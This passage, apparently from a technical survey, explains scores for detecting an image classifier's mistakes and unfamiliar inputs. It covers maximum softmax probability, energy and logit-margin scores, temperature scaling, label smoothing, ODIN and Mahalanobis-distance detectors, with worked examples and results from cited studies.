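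In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave nearly the same MSP to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. This is only one pair of images, and over the whole set of house numbers the energy score had a slightly lower AUROC than the MSP (91.0 against 91.9), although it had a better FPR at 95% TPR (36% against 48%).

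Their theoretical argument that ordinary training raises the energy scores of familiar images is also weaker than it may seem. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class, which stays the same if all of an image's logits rise by the same amount. Training can therefore affect the common level of the logits only indirectly, and the loss doesn't require that level to be higher for familiar images.

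Whether magnitude helps can also depend on how the network was trained. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that train a network on example outliers and push the outliers' features towards zero. On ImageNet, when the outliers resembled some of the known classes, the features of those classes shrank too. Scores that use magnitude, such as the max logit, then worsened the loss of performance.

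### Magnitude as noise for ordinary mistakes

Softmax discards the overall magnitude of the logits, which may help when detecting in-distribution mistakes. Suppose two photographs have the logits (10, 5, 0) and (5, 0, −5), and their softmax probabilities are right. Both predictions then have a 0.7% chance of being wrong, but the max logit ranks the first well above the second. Anything that changes the size of the logits without changing the chance of a mistake adds noise to the max-logit ranking.

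The energy score has a further problem. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the MSP gives log(MSP) = max logit − energy score, or:

energy score = max logit − log(MSP)

For the reddish animal this is 4.0 + 0.23 = 4.23. Since log(MSP) is never positive, subtracting it always adds something, and it adds more when the MSP is low. At a fixed max logit, a *less* certain prediction therefore gets a *higher* energy score:

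| Logits | MSP | Max logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, −4) | 0.999 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (4, 2.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 4 | 4.23 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.33 | 4 | 5.10 |

If their largest logits are equal, an energy detector gives a three-way tie a higher score than a nearly certain prediction. This can make sense for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an image that strongly resembles a dog, a fox and a cat is probably an animal of a familiar kind, but it makes no sense for detecting mistakes, because the predicted label is close to a guess. The score can exceed the largest logit by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

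Liu and colleagues use the same identity to argue against using the MSP for OOD detection. Familiar images tend to have both a higher max logit and a higher energy score. The logarithm of the MSP is the max logit minus the energy score, so part of the signal cancels.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared these scores on ordinary mistakes. They took four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything except a new final layer, and trained that layer on each of four datasets. Over the 16 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.876 for the MSP, 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.870 for negative entropy, 0.804 for the max logit and 0.784 for the energy score. The energy score did worse than the max logit on all four datasets, as expected from the identity.

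The gap was large on photographs of landscapes and buildings, where the MSP had an AUROC of 0.892 and the energy score 0.686, but small on retinal scans, where the figures were 0.778 and 0.767. Kalita and Singh attribute the weakness of the energy score to the new final layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. They trained each of these layers for only five passes through the data, so the gap might be smaller for networks trained in the usual way.

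### Why the MSP could be the best possible score

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives a good theoretical reason to expect the MSP to do well. The argument for the rule is short when all mistakes are equally bad. Under 0/1 loss, accepting a wrong prediction gives a loss of 1 and accepting a correct one gives a loss of 0. Suppose rejecting a prediction gives a loss of 0.3.

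If the softmax probabilities are the true class probabilities, accepting "dog" for the reddish animal has an expected loss of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. That is less than the 0.3 loss for rejecting, so the detector should accept. In general, it should accept whenever 1 − MSP is below the rejection loss, which here means whenever the MSP is above 0.7. The same rule holds for every input, so a single threshold on the MSP minimizes the total expected loss.

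Many operators can't assign a numerical loss to a rejection. They might instead want to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the error rate below some limit, or to make as few mistakes as possible at a fixed coverage. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for both of these goals and for minimizing expected loss when the loss from a rejection is known. Only the threshold and the treatment of predictions exactly on it differ.

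At a fixed coverage, a detector accepts the fewest mistakes on average when it accepts the predictions most likely to be right, because any other selection can be improved by a swap. For example, if it accepts a prediction with a 70% chance of being right and rejects one with a 90% chance, swapping the two keeps the coverage the same and lowers the expected number of accepted mistakes by 0.2.

Franc and colleagues also show that for any fixed classifier, even a suboptimal one, the best detector thresholds the true probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong. Only the order of the scores matters, so the MSP is optimal as long as a higher MSP always means a higher chance of being right.

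*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) reaches a similar result using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best way to choose between two hypotheses, in this case that the prediction is correct or that it is wrong. If, on every input, the MSP equals the true probability that the prediction is correct, no other score accepts fewer mistakes while rejecting the same share of correct predictions. This holds at every point on the ROC curve, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

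They show that the logit margin is also optimal if, in addition, nearly all the probability belongs to the top two classes. The MSP is then approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), which depends only on the margin. For the reddish animal, the approximation gives 0.82 instead of 0.80.

### Where the premise fails

The premise can't hold for an image from a new class. For a raccoon, the true probabilities of dog, fox and cat are all zero, but their softmax probabilities still add to one. The optimality argument therefore doesn't support the MSP for new-class shift.

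The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can also fail on familiar inputs. Developers usually tune modern networks for accuracy, and a change that makes more labels correct can make the probabilities worse. Cattelan and Silva suggest that a network trained instead to estimate class probabilities should already have a good MSP, because training would have made any simple improvement.

Errors in the probabilities cause problems when they change how the predictions rank. Suppose a network reports 0.85 for a "fox" prediction whose true chance of being right is 0.70, and 0.75 for a "dog" prediction whose true chance is 0.80. Any threshold that accepts the dog prediction also accepts the fox prediction, although the dog prediction is more likely to be right.

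*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives an example with two overlapping classes. Where they overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other, so no single threshold rejects the right inputs. A separate threshold for each class solves the problem in this example.

They also tried a separate threshold for each of five land-cover types in remote-sensing images of farmland in England, using two classifiers. The accepted predictions were more accurate than with one threshold. But the comparison favoured their method, because they chose the thresholds on the same test data and setting all five equal gives the same result as a single threshold.

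Good calibration, as normally measured, isn't enough to restore the guarantee. Suppose a classifier makes many predictions with an MSP of 0.8. Half are certain to be right, and each of the others has a 60% chance. Overall, 80% are right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that level. But the MSP gives both halves the same score, and a better score could separate them. Heng and Soh's theorem requires the MSP to equal the probability of being right for each input, which is a much stronger condition than matching it on average.

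### Tests on 84 image classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested these scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, leaving the networks unchanged so that only the score differed. They randomly divided 50,000 labelled images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten different splits. The results below are for the untuned scores.

Their main measure was a normalized AURC. The ordinary AURC depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, which makes it hard to compare the quality of scores across 84 networks. They therefore rescaled it:

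normalized AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC)

The ideal AURC is the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions, and a random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate. The normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. In the earlier list of ten predictions, the AURC was 0.095 and the error rate was 0.20. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.031, so the normalized AURC is (0.095 − 0.031) / (0.20 − 0.031), or about 0.38.

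The detailed results cover two networks. VGG16 is an older network with fairly low accuracy, but its MSP detects mistakes well. EfficientNet-V2-XL is much more accurate, but in an earlier benchmark its MSP had the worst AUROC of all the models tested.

| Score (lower is better) | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Negative Gini index | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Softmax margin | 0.190 | 0.382 |
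| Negative entropy | 0.197 | 0.597 |
| Logit margin | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Max logit | 0.338 | 0.768 |

On VGG16 the MSP is the best of the six scores, as the theory would suggest if its probabilities are roughly in the right order. On EfficientNet-V2-XL the logit margin is far better than the MSP and comes close to the MSP's result on VGG16. EfficientNet's logits therefore contained the information needed to rank its predictions, but the MSP didn't reflect it well. The max logit is the worst score on both networks.

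When EfficientNet-V2-XL's predictions are accepted or rejected by their maximum softmax probability (MSP), the error rate among accepted predictions never falls below 5%, however many are rejected. At low coverage, rejecting more predictions raises the error rate. With a large vision transformer, selecting by MSP can reduce the error rate to 2% while accepting 62% of the predictions.

Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that some networks are *underconfident*. Such a network can give too much probability to classes that are unlikely to be right, and with a thousand classes, these small amounts add up. Suppose the top logit is 8, the runner-up is 4 and the other 998 are all 0. The MSP is then 0.74. Raising those 998 logits to 1 lowers the MSP to 0.52, although the logit margin between the top two classes is still 4.

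This would also explain why negative entropy does so badly on EfficientNet-V2-XL, since it adds up a contribution from every class. The cause of the underconfidence is less certain. Cattelan and Silva suspect training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give a little probability to every wrong class.

The VGG16 results show that the logit margin can't safely replace the MSP on every network. Cattelan and Silva averaged each score's improvement over the MSP across all 84 networks, counting improvements of 0.01 or less as zero. The average was 0.055 for the logit margin and 0.020 for the softmax margin. It was zero for the max logit, negative entropy and negative Gini index, so none of these three improved on the MSP by more than 0.01 on any network. The average ignores networks where a score does worse than the MSP, which is reasonable only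 if the operator can check for this on labelled data and go back to the MSP. Rescaling the logits before computing the scores removes much of the difference between them.

### When the MSP rounds to one

The MSP can also fail because of rounding. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so a probability of 0.99999999 becomes exactly 1. With two classes, the MSP rounds to 1 when the logit margin is above about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. Predictions with margins of 20 and 30 therefore get the same MSP in 32-bit arithmetic, although the other class's probability is about 22,000 times higher at a margin of 20 than at 30.

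Jaeger and colleagues came across this fault when they tried to save disk space by storing logits as 16-bit numbers. The MSP suddenly became much worse at ranking predictions. Going back to the usual 32 bits only partly fixed it. For their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Precision | Predictions with an MSP rounded to 1 | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 69 | 7.6 |
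| 32-bit | 82% | 86 | 3.5 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 95 | 0.95 |

The network and its predictions are the same in every row. Rounding gives some correct and wrong predictions the same score, which lowers the AUROC. A threshold can't separate these predictions, so the detector has to accept or reject them together.

Rounding lowers the AUROC most for accurate networks with very large logits. For a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93.7 in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding also has little effect on the AUROC when nearly all the affected predictions are correct. On a dataset of house numbers, 17% of the convolutional network's predictions had confidences that rounded to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but the AUROC fell by less than 0.1 points.

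Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. The logit margin and the max logit don't involve exponentials, so they avoid this rounding error, which can distort comparisons with softmax scores. For example, if a paper reports that the max logit beats the MSP on a vision transformer, some of the advantage may come from rounding if the softmax was computed in 32-bit arithmetic. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this could also affect published results on OOD detection.

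## Temperature scaling and its effect on the ranking of predictions

Temperature scaling divides each of a classifier's logits by a positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a T below 1 concentrates it on the top class. For the photograph of the reddish animal, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.95 at T = 0.5, 0.80 at T = 1 and 0.61 at T = 2. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy stay the same.

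Temperature scaling is usually used to make the MSP a better estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Misclassification detection doesn't require this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But temperature scaling can also change that order, which can improve or worsen detection.

### Fitting T

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They freeze the trained network, run it on held-out labelled images, and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −log(p) over those images, where p is the softmax probability of the true class.

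Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 2.2 on each of 100 validation images. Its MSP is 0.90 on every image, but it classifies only 80 of them correctly. The negative log-likelihood is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545. Raising T to about 1.6 lowers the MSP to 0.80 and the negative log-likelihood to 0.500, the lowest value any T can give.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the best T as the one at which the negative log-likelihood equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the average loss the network would have if its probabilities were right. In the example, the entropy is 0.325 at T = 1, well below the actual loss of 0.545, so the network is overconfident. At T = 1.6, both are 0.500.

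They also prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so finding the minimum is easy. But if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. If it made none only because the set was small, temperature scaling will make it more overconfident. One remedy they mention is to forbid values of T below 1.

Guo and colleagues measured calibration before and after temperature scaling with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into 15 equal intervals of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each interval, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each interval. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.3% to 2.0% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet.

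More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single number with a full matrix and an offset for each class, raised the ECE of the same CIFAR-100 network to 25.5% because it has far too many parameters for a small validation set. It can also change the predicted classes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes them.

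Guo and colleagues give a plausible reason why a single temperature, T, can correct much of a network's miscalibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the test images got worse. Much of the deterioration in the probabilities was general overconfidence, which a single T could remove.

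### Calibrated scores that can't rank

Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy over groups of predictions, while ranking is how individual predictions are ordered by score. A detector can do one perfectly and still fail at the other. For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time and the detector gives every prediction a score of 0.80, the scores are calibrated on average. But mistakes and correct predictions all have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them.

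In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) make this point with two imaginary stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
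| Always reports 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reports 0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 |

The second model is badly calibrated, since its predictions with a confidence of 0.6 are always right and those with 0.4 are always wrong. An investor could still avoid every bad trade by ignoring the 0.4 predictions.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the MSP, such as squaring it, can also change calibration without changing the ranking of the predictions.

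### When T changes the order

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, but it can change the order of inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the ranking a detector needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the common description that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions, explaining that the top class is unchanged, but this is true only of the ranking of classes for one input.

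With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves this ranking. The MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin/T)), which rises with the logit margin at any T, so it always ranks predictions by their margins.

With more classes, the MSP depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others:

1/MSP = 1 + the sum of exp(−gap/T) over the other classes

T changes the terms of this sum by different amounts. For example, a photograph A with logits (4, 3, −10, −10) has one logit close to the largest and two far below it, while a photograph B with logits (4, 2, 2, 2) has three moderately below it.

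| T | MSP of A | MSP of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

At T = 1, A ranks above B, and a threshold of 0.72 accepts A and rejects B. At T = 0.5, B ranks above A, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts B. The order switches at T = 0.91, so even a small temperature correction can reverse the ranking. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising T never lowers the entropy of a prediction, but the order can change because entropy increases by different amounts for different inputs.

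The limits show what each direction does. When T is very small, exp(−gap/T) shrinks so fast with the gap that only the closest rival matters. The MSP is then approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−margin/T)), and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. The margin is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B comes first. (A small T also makes more MSPs round to exactly 1, so it is safer to compute the logit margin directly.)

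When T is very large, every gap/T is close to zero and exp(−gap/T) is approximately 1 − gap/T. With K classes, the sum of all the gaps is K × (max logit − mean logit). Substituting this into the formula gives:

MSP ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (max logit − mean logit)/T)

A large T therefore ranks predictions by the max logit minus the mean logit. This difference is 4 − (−3.25) = 7.25 for A and 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for B, so A ranks higher. A's two very unlikely classes lower its mean logit and so raise its score, although they have almost no bearing on whether the predicted class is right.

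Changing the temperature T can change how softmax confidence ranks predictions, and no one ranking is correct in general. If the softmax probabilities at T = 1 were the true class probabilities, any T that changed the ranking would make the detector worse. In real networks they aren't, so the best T for ranking has to be chosen using labelled data.

### Choosing T for the ranking

Cattelan and Silva chose T in two ways for the ImageNet classifiers they had tested with untuned scores. The first was the usual method of minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For the second, they searched from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 for the T with the lowest AURC on the 5,000 tuning images. The table gives the normalized AURC on the test images, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

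| Score (lower is better) | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, T fitted for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, T fitted for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Max logit after logit normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting T for likelihood gives about a third of the improvement that fitting it for AURC does. AUROC also rises, from 0.773 without scaling to 0.811 with the likelihood fit and 0.861 with the AURC fit. The AURC fit almost exactly matches the untuned logit margin, which scored 0.194, as the small-T limit would suggest. The best T for ranking was generally below 1.

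VGG16's ranking of predictions hardly changes under either fit, though the likelihood fit makes it very slightly worse. The model's MSP already ranked predictions about as well as any other method tested.

With improvements of 0.01 or less counted as zero, fitting T for likelihood improved the MSP by an average of 0.037 across all 84 classifiers, and fitting T for AURC improved it by 0.058. The untuned logit margin gave an average improvement of 0.055, but it did worse than the MSP on some networks, such as VGG16.

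Logit normalization, the last row of the table, did slightly better than either temperature. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean logit from every logit.
2. Raise the absolute value of each result to a power p, add these up, and take the p-th root of the sum.
3. Divide the largest result from step 1 by this number.

With p = 4, the score is 0.76 for photograph A and 0.99 for photograph B. The order is the same as with a small T, because a high power makes the largest logits dominate the sum. Multiplying all of an image's logits by the same number doesn't change its score, so the method also removes the overall magnitude that makes the raw max logit a poor detector of mistakes.

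Dividing by a number that depends on the image is like giving each image its own temperature. In a thousand-class network, most logits are close to the mean, so subtracting the mean in step 1 leaves them near zero, and raising them to a power makes them nearly vanish. The softmax gives each of these classes a small probability. Lowering T enough to suppress these probabilities also suppresses those of some stronger competing classes.

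The average improvement was 0.069 when Cattelan and Silva tuned p for each network, 0.068 when they fixed it at 5, and only 0.015 when they fixed it at 2, which gives the ordinary Euclidean length. Because the method tunes just one whole number, it also works with less data. With 500 tuning images instead of 5,000, the average improvement was still 0.067, while the improvement from the AURC-fitted temperature dropped to 0.052.

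Tuning gave a considerable improvement over the MSP on 58 of the 84 networks (69%). This count covers tuning methods in general, and logit normalization in particular, so changing T alone may not have helped all 58. No method gave a meaningful improvement on the other 26.

EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't get its error rate below 5% with the ordinary MSP, but after tuning it could reach 2% while accepting 55% of its predictions.

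### Underconfidence and label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 tended to rank their mistakes well, while networks with more moderate confidences tended to rank them badly and gain most from tuning. They had expected overconfidence to cause poor rankings, since temperature scaling was introduced to correct overconfidence.

The thousand-class example from the discussion of softmax scores helps explain why. The top logit is 8, the runner-up is 4, and the other 998 are 0. At T = 1, the 998 unlikely classes together get 18 times as much probability as the runner-up, so the MSP mostly reflects those unlikely classes. At T = 0.5, they get a third as much as the runner-up. In a real network, EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th or lower together had about twice the runner-up's probability at T = 1 and about 0.5% of it after temperature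 scaling.

Fitting T for likelihood and fitting it for AURC can therefore give different temperatures. In the ImageNet calibration tests, the ECE was 13.1% for the untuned MSP and 3.0% with T fitted for likelihood. Fitting T for AURC ranked mistakes better than fitting it for likelihood, but the ECE was 10.4%.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) traced at least part of the problem to label smoothing, which Cattelan and Silva had suspected. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet from scratch, varying only the amount of smoothing, and did the same with a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the detector accepted nearly every prediction, but raised it at lower coverage, and more smoothing did more harm. When they required an error rate of 1% on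 ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing could accept almost no predictions.

In theory, label smoothing shouldn't affect the ranking of predictions. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the training target for a class with true probability q becomes 0.9q + 0.0001. A higher q still gives a higher target, so a network that matched these targets exactly would rank its predictions correctly.

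Real networks don't match the smoothed targets exactly, so how label smoothing acts during training matters. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the softmax probability minus the target. Smoothing lowers the average target for the predicted class by 0.1q − 0.0001, where q is the probability that the prediction is correct. The reduction is about 0.1 when q is 1 and 0.05 when q is 0.5. Smoothing therefore holds down the top logit most when the prediction is likely to be correct, which brings the scores of correct predictions closer to those of mistakes.

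Xia and colleagues found that logit normalization recovers most of the ranking quality lost to label smoothing, because it penalizes predictions more as their top logit rises. They also noticed that many of the published networks that ranked their predictions poorly had been trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing is so standard on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it, so an operator who downloads a network may not know it was used.

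### Does better calibration help?

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several popular calibration methods separate mistakes from correct predictions. Most of these methods change how the network is trained. They include label smoothing, mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. The results below are for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

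| Training | ECE (%) | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 | 90.8 | 9.9 |
| Mixup | 3.0 | 86.9 | 15.1 |
| Focal loss | 1.6 | 90.7 | 10.7 |
| Flat minima | 0.5 | 93.8 | 5.6 |

Mixup and focal loss improved the calibration but not the ranking. Label smoothing worsened the ranking most, lowering the AUROC to 81.9 and raising the AURC to 24.5. The results were similar on three other networks, though less clear on CIFAR-100, where mixup improved the AURC slightly for two networks and clearly for a third. Because these methods retrain the classifier, the AUROC figures alone would be weak evidence of worse ranking, but on CIFAR-10 the AURC got worse too.

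According to Zhu and colleagues, these methods do harm because they reduce overconfidence by lowering the confidence of all predictions, including easy ones that deserve a high score. This removes information about which images were hard. The average confidence then matches the accuracy better, but the scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap more.

In their tests, ordinary temperature scaling made the ranking slightly worse when they fitted the temperature T on a validation set. The improvement was negligible even when they chose T on the test images themselves, which gives the method an unfair advantage.

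Galil and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion from 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Fitting T for likelihood raised AUROC for most of them but lowered it for some. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted T below 1, and those with a T above 1 tended to get worse.

This pattern could explain why the two studies differ. Small networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR are usually overconfident, so fitting T to maximize likelihood gives a value above 1 and moves the ranking towards the max logit minus the mean. Many of the published ImageNet networks are underconfident, so the fitted T is below 1 and the ranking moves towards the logit margin. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it agrees with Cattelan and Silva's finding that the best T for ranking is usually below 1. If it is right, forbidding values below 1 as a precaution when the validation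 set is small would rule out the cases where temperature scaling helps most.

Calibration and ranking can improve together, as they did with the method in the last row of the table. That method looks for "flat minima", which are network weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. It averages the weights from different points in training, and it also trains the network to do well even when its weights are slightly disturbed. Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction can stay correct under such disturbances only if it has a good margin, so this training should widen the gap between correct and wrong predictions. Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, also tended to improve both the ECE and the AUROC in Galil and colleagues' comparison.

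Across their 523 networks, better calibration was only loosely associated with better ranking (a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and AUROC). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNet-family networks but +0.76 among 28 XCiT networks, where better-calibrated networks tended to be worse at ranking. A low ECE is therefore poor evidence that a network's MSP will detect its mistakes.

An operator who needs both a good ranking and believable probabilities can first choose the score that ranks predictions best on labelled data, whether or not it looks like a probability. The operator can then fit an increasing function that converts this score into the observed chance of being right. Because the function is increasing, it preserves the ranking.

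### ODIN and very large temperatures

The temperatures so far have mostly been within a small factor of 1. ODIN, a method for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images that Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, typically uses a T of 1,000. It combines this with a small change to the image:

1. Run the network and divide the logits by T before the softmax.
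2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the MSP.
3. Change every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the network on the altered image and use the new MSP, with the same T, as the score.

Step 3 changes the pixels to make the predicted class more likely, the reverse of a common adversarial attack, in order to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The logarithm of the MSP rises by roughly the size of the pixel change times the sum of its sensitivities to all the pixels. If familiar images are more sensitive, as ODIN assumes, their scores rise more than those of unfamiliar images. The step requires an extra run of the network and a backward pass to calculate the sensitivities.

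At T = 1,000, the MSP is not useful as a probability. For the reddish animal it is 0.334, barely above the 0.333 that each of the three classes would get if their logits were equal. In the large-T limit, the MSP ranks predictions by the max logit minus the mean logit, so doubling T when it is already this large hardly affects the order.

A calibrating T therefore has to make confidence match accuracy on labelled images from the training distribution, while ODIN's T only has to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The magnitude of the logits may help with that separation, as it did for the max logit.

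For ordinary mistakes, a very large T is likely to be a bad choice. Cattelan and Silva found that the mean logit was close to zero in most of their ImageNet networks, so the max logit minus the mean is almost the same as the max logit in those networks. The max logit was the worst of the six untuned scores on both EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, extended the earlier tests to OOD methods and found that some of them, including ODIN, tend to hinder the detection of misclassified images. They attribute this to the methods giving correct predictions on familiar images scores that are too low.

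## Density models and what they can say about a prediction

The scores described so far are all computed from the logits, which compare the trained classes with one another. Density scores instead depend on how close an input, or the network's features for it, is to the training data. The best-known density detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread.

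### Building the Mahalanobis detector

The detector needs a trained classifier and its labelled training images, but no retraining:

1. Run the network on every training image and record the penultimate features, which are the numbers that enter the final layer.
2. Average the features within each class, which gives one mean per class.
3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features, and calculate a single covariance matrix from all these differences. The matrix describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
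4. For a new image, measure the squared distance from its features to every class mean, in units of that covariance.
5. Take the smallest of these distances and make it negative, so that a higher score means a closer match.

With z for the image's features, μ for the mean of a class and Σ for the shared covariance, the distance in step 4 is:

squared distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance is the sum of (gap / standard deviation)² over the features. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 within each class. An image whose features are 3 and 1 above the fox mean has a squared distance of (3/3)² + (1/0.5)² = 5. The gap of 1 in the second feature adds four times as much as the gap of 3 in the first. If the features are correlated, the formula gives the same result as rotating them into uncorrelated directions, called principal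 components, and computing the same sum over those.

The classes share one covariance matrix partly because estimating a separate one for each class takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix of 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse.

None of these steps uses the predicted class. If the network labels a fox "dog" but the fox's features are close to the fox mean, the wrong prediction still gets a good score.

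### From distances back to the softmax

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the log density of an image under a class is a constant minus half its squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean. Ranking images by their Mahalanobis score is then the same as ranking them by their log density under the closest class.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the detector and justified it through Gaussian discriminant analysis. This older method of classification fits a Gaussian to each class and then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class. Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

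zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μᵀΣ⁻¹z + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the classes. The paper's supplement shows that this leaves a softmax whose logits are μᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ plus the logarithm of the class's frequency. These logits are weighted sums of the features plus a constant, like those of a network's final layer.

Lee and colleagues suggested that a softmax classifier's features might also follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, but many other distributions lead to the same softmax. They also found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax on three datasets. This is good evidence that the class means are well separated, but it doesn't test whether the density is accurate far from them.

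### Two classes on a line

A small example shows what the cancelled term contains. Suppose each input x is a single number from one of two equally common classes, both Gaussian with variance 1, the first with mean −2 and the second with mean 2. The classifier outputs the true class probabilities, so it predicts the second class whenever x is above zero.

| x | Chance that the prediction is wrong | MSP | Squared distance to the nearest mean |
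|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 9 million | 0.9999999 | 4 |
| 10 | practically zero | 1 | 64 |

The points x = 0 and x = 4 are both two standard deviations from the nearest mean, so the Mahalanobis detector gives them the same score, even though the prediction at x = 0 has a 50% chance of being right and the one at x = 4 is almost certainly right. The score doesn't measure ambiguity between the classes, so any threshold that rejects x = 0 also rejects x = 4 and everything beyond it.

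The MSP has the opposite fault. It gives x = 10 the highest score in the table, although a value that far from the mean turns up about once in 10¹⁵ draws from the second class. An operator who sees such a value should suspect a broken sensor or a new class. The near-certainty holds only if the input comes from one of the two classes, and the MSP doesn't measure whether it does.

Raw logits don't help here. They are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, so the max logit is 2 at x = 2, 6 at x = 4 and 18 at x = 10. The energy score rises similarly. Up to a constant, the log density is the energy score minus x²/2, a term that cancels in the softmax.

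Hendrickx and colleagues use the term *ambiguity rejection* for declining to classify inputs like x = 0, where the classes overlap, and *novelty rejection* for declining to classify inputs like x = 10, which are unlike any training example. Catching in-distribution mistakes often requires ambiguity rejection, but a density model mainly provides novelty rejection.

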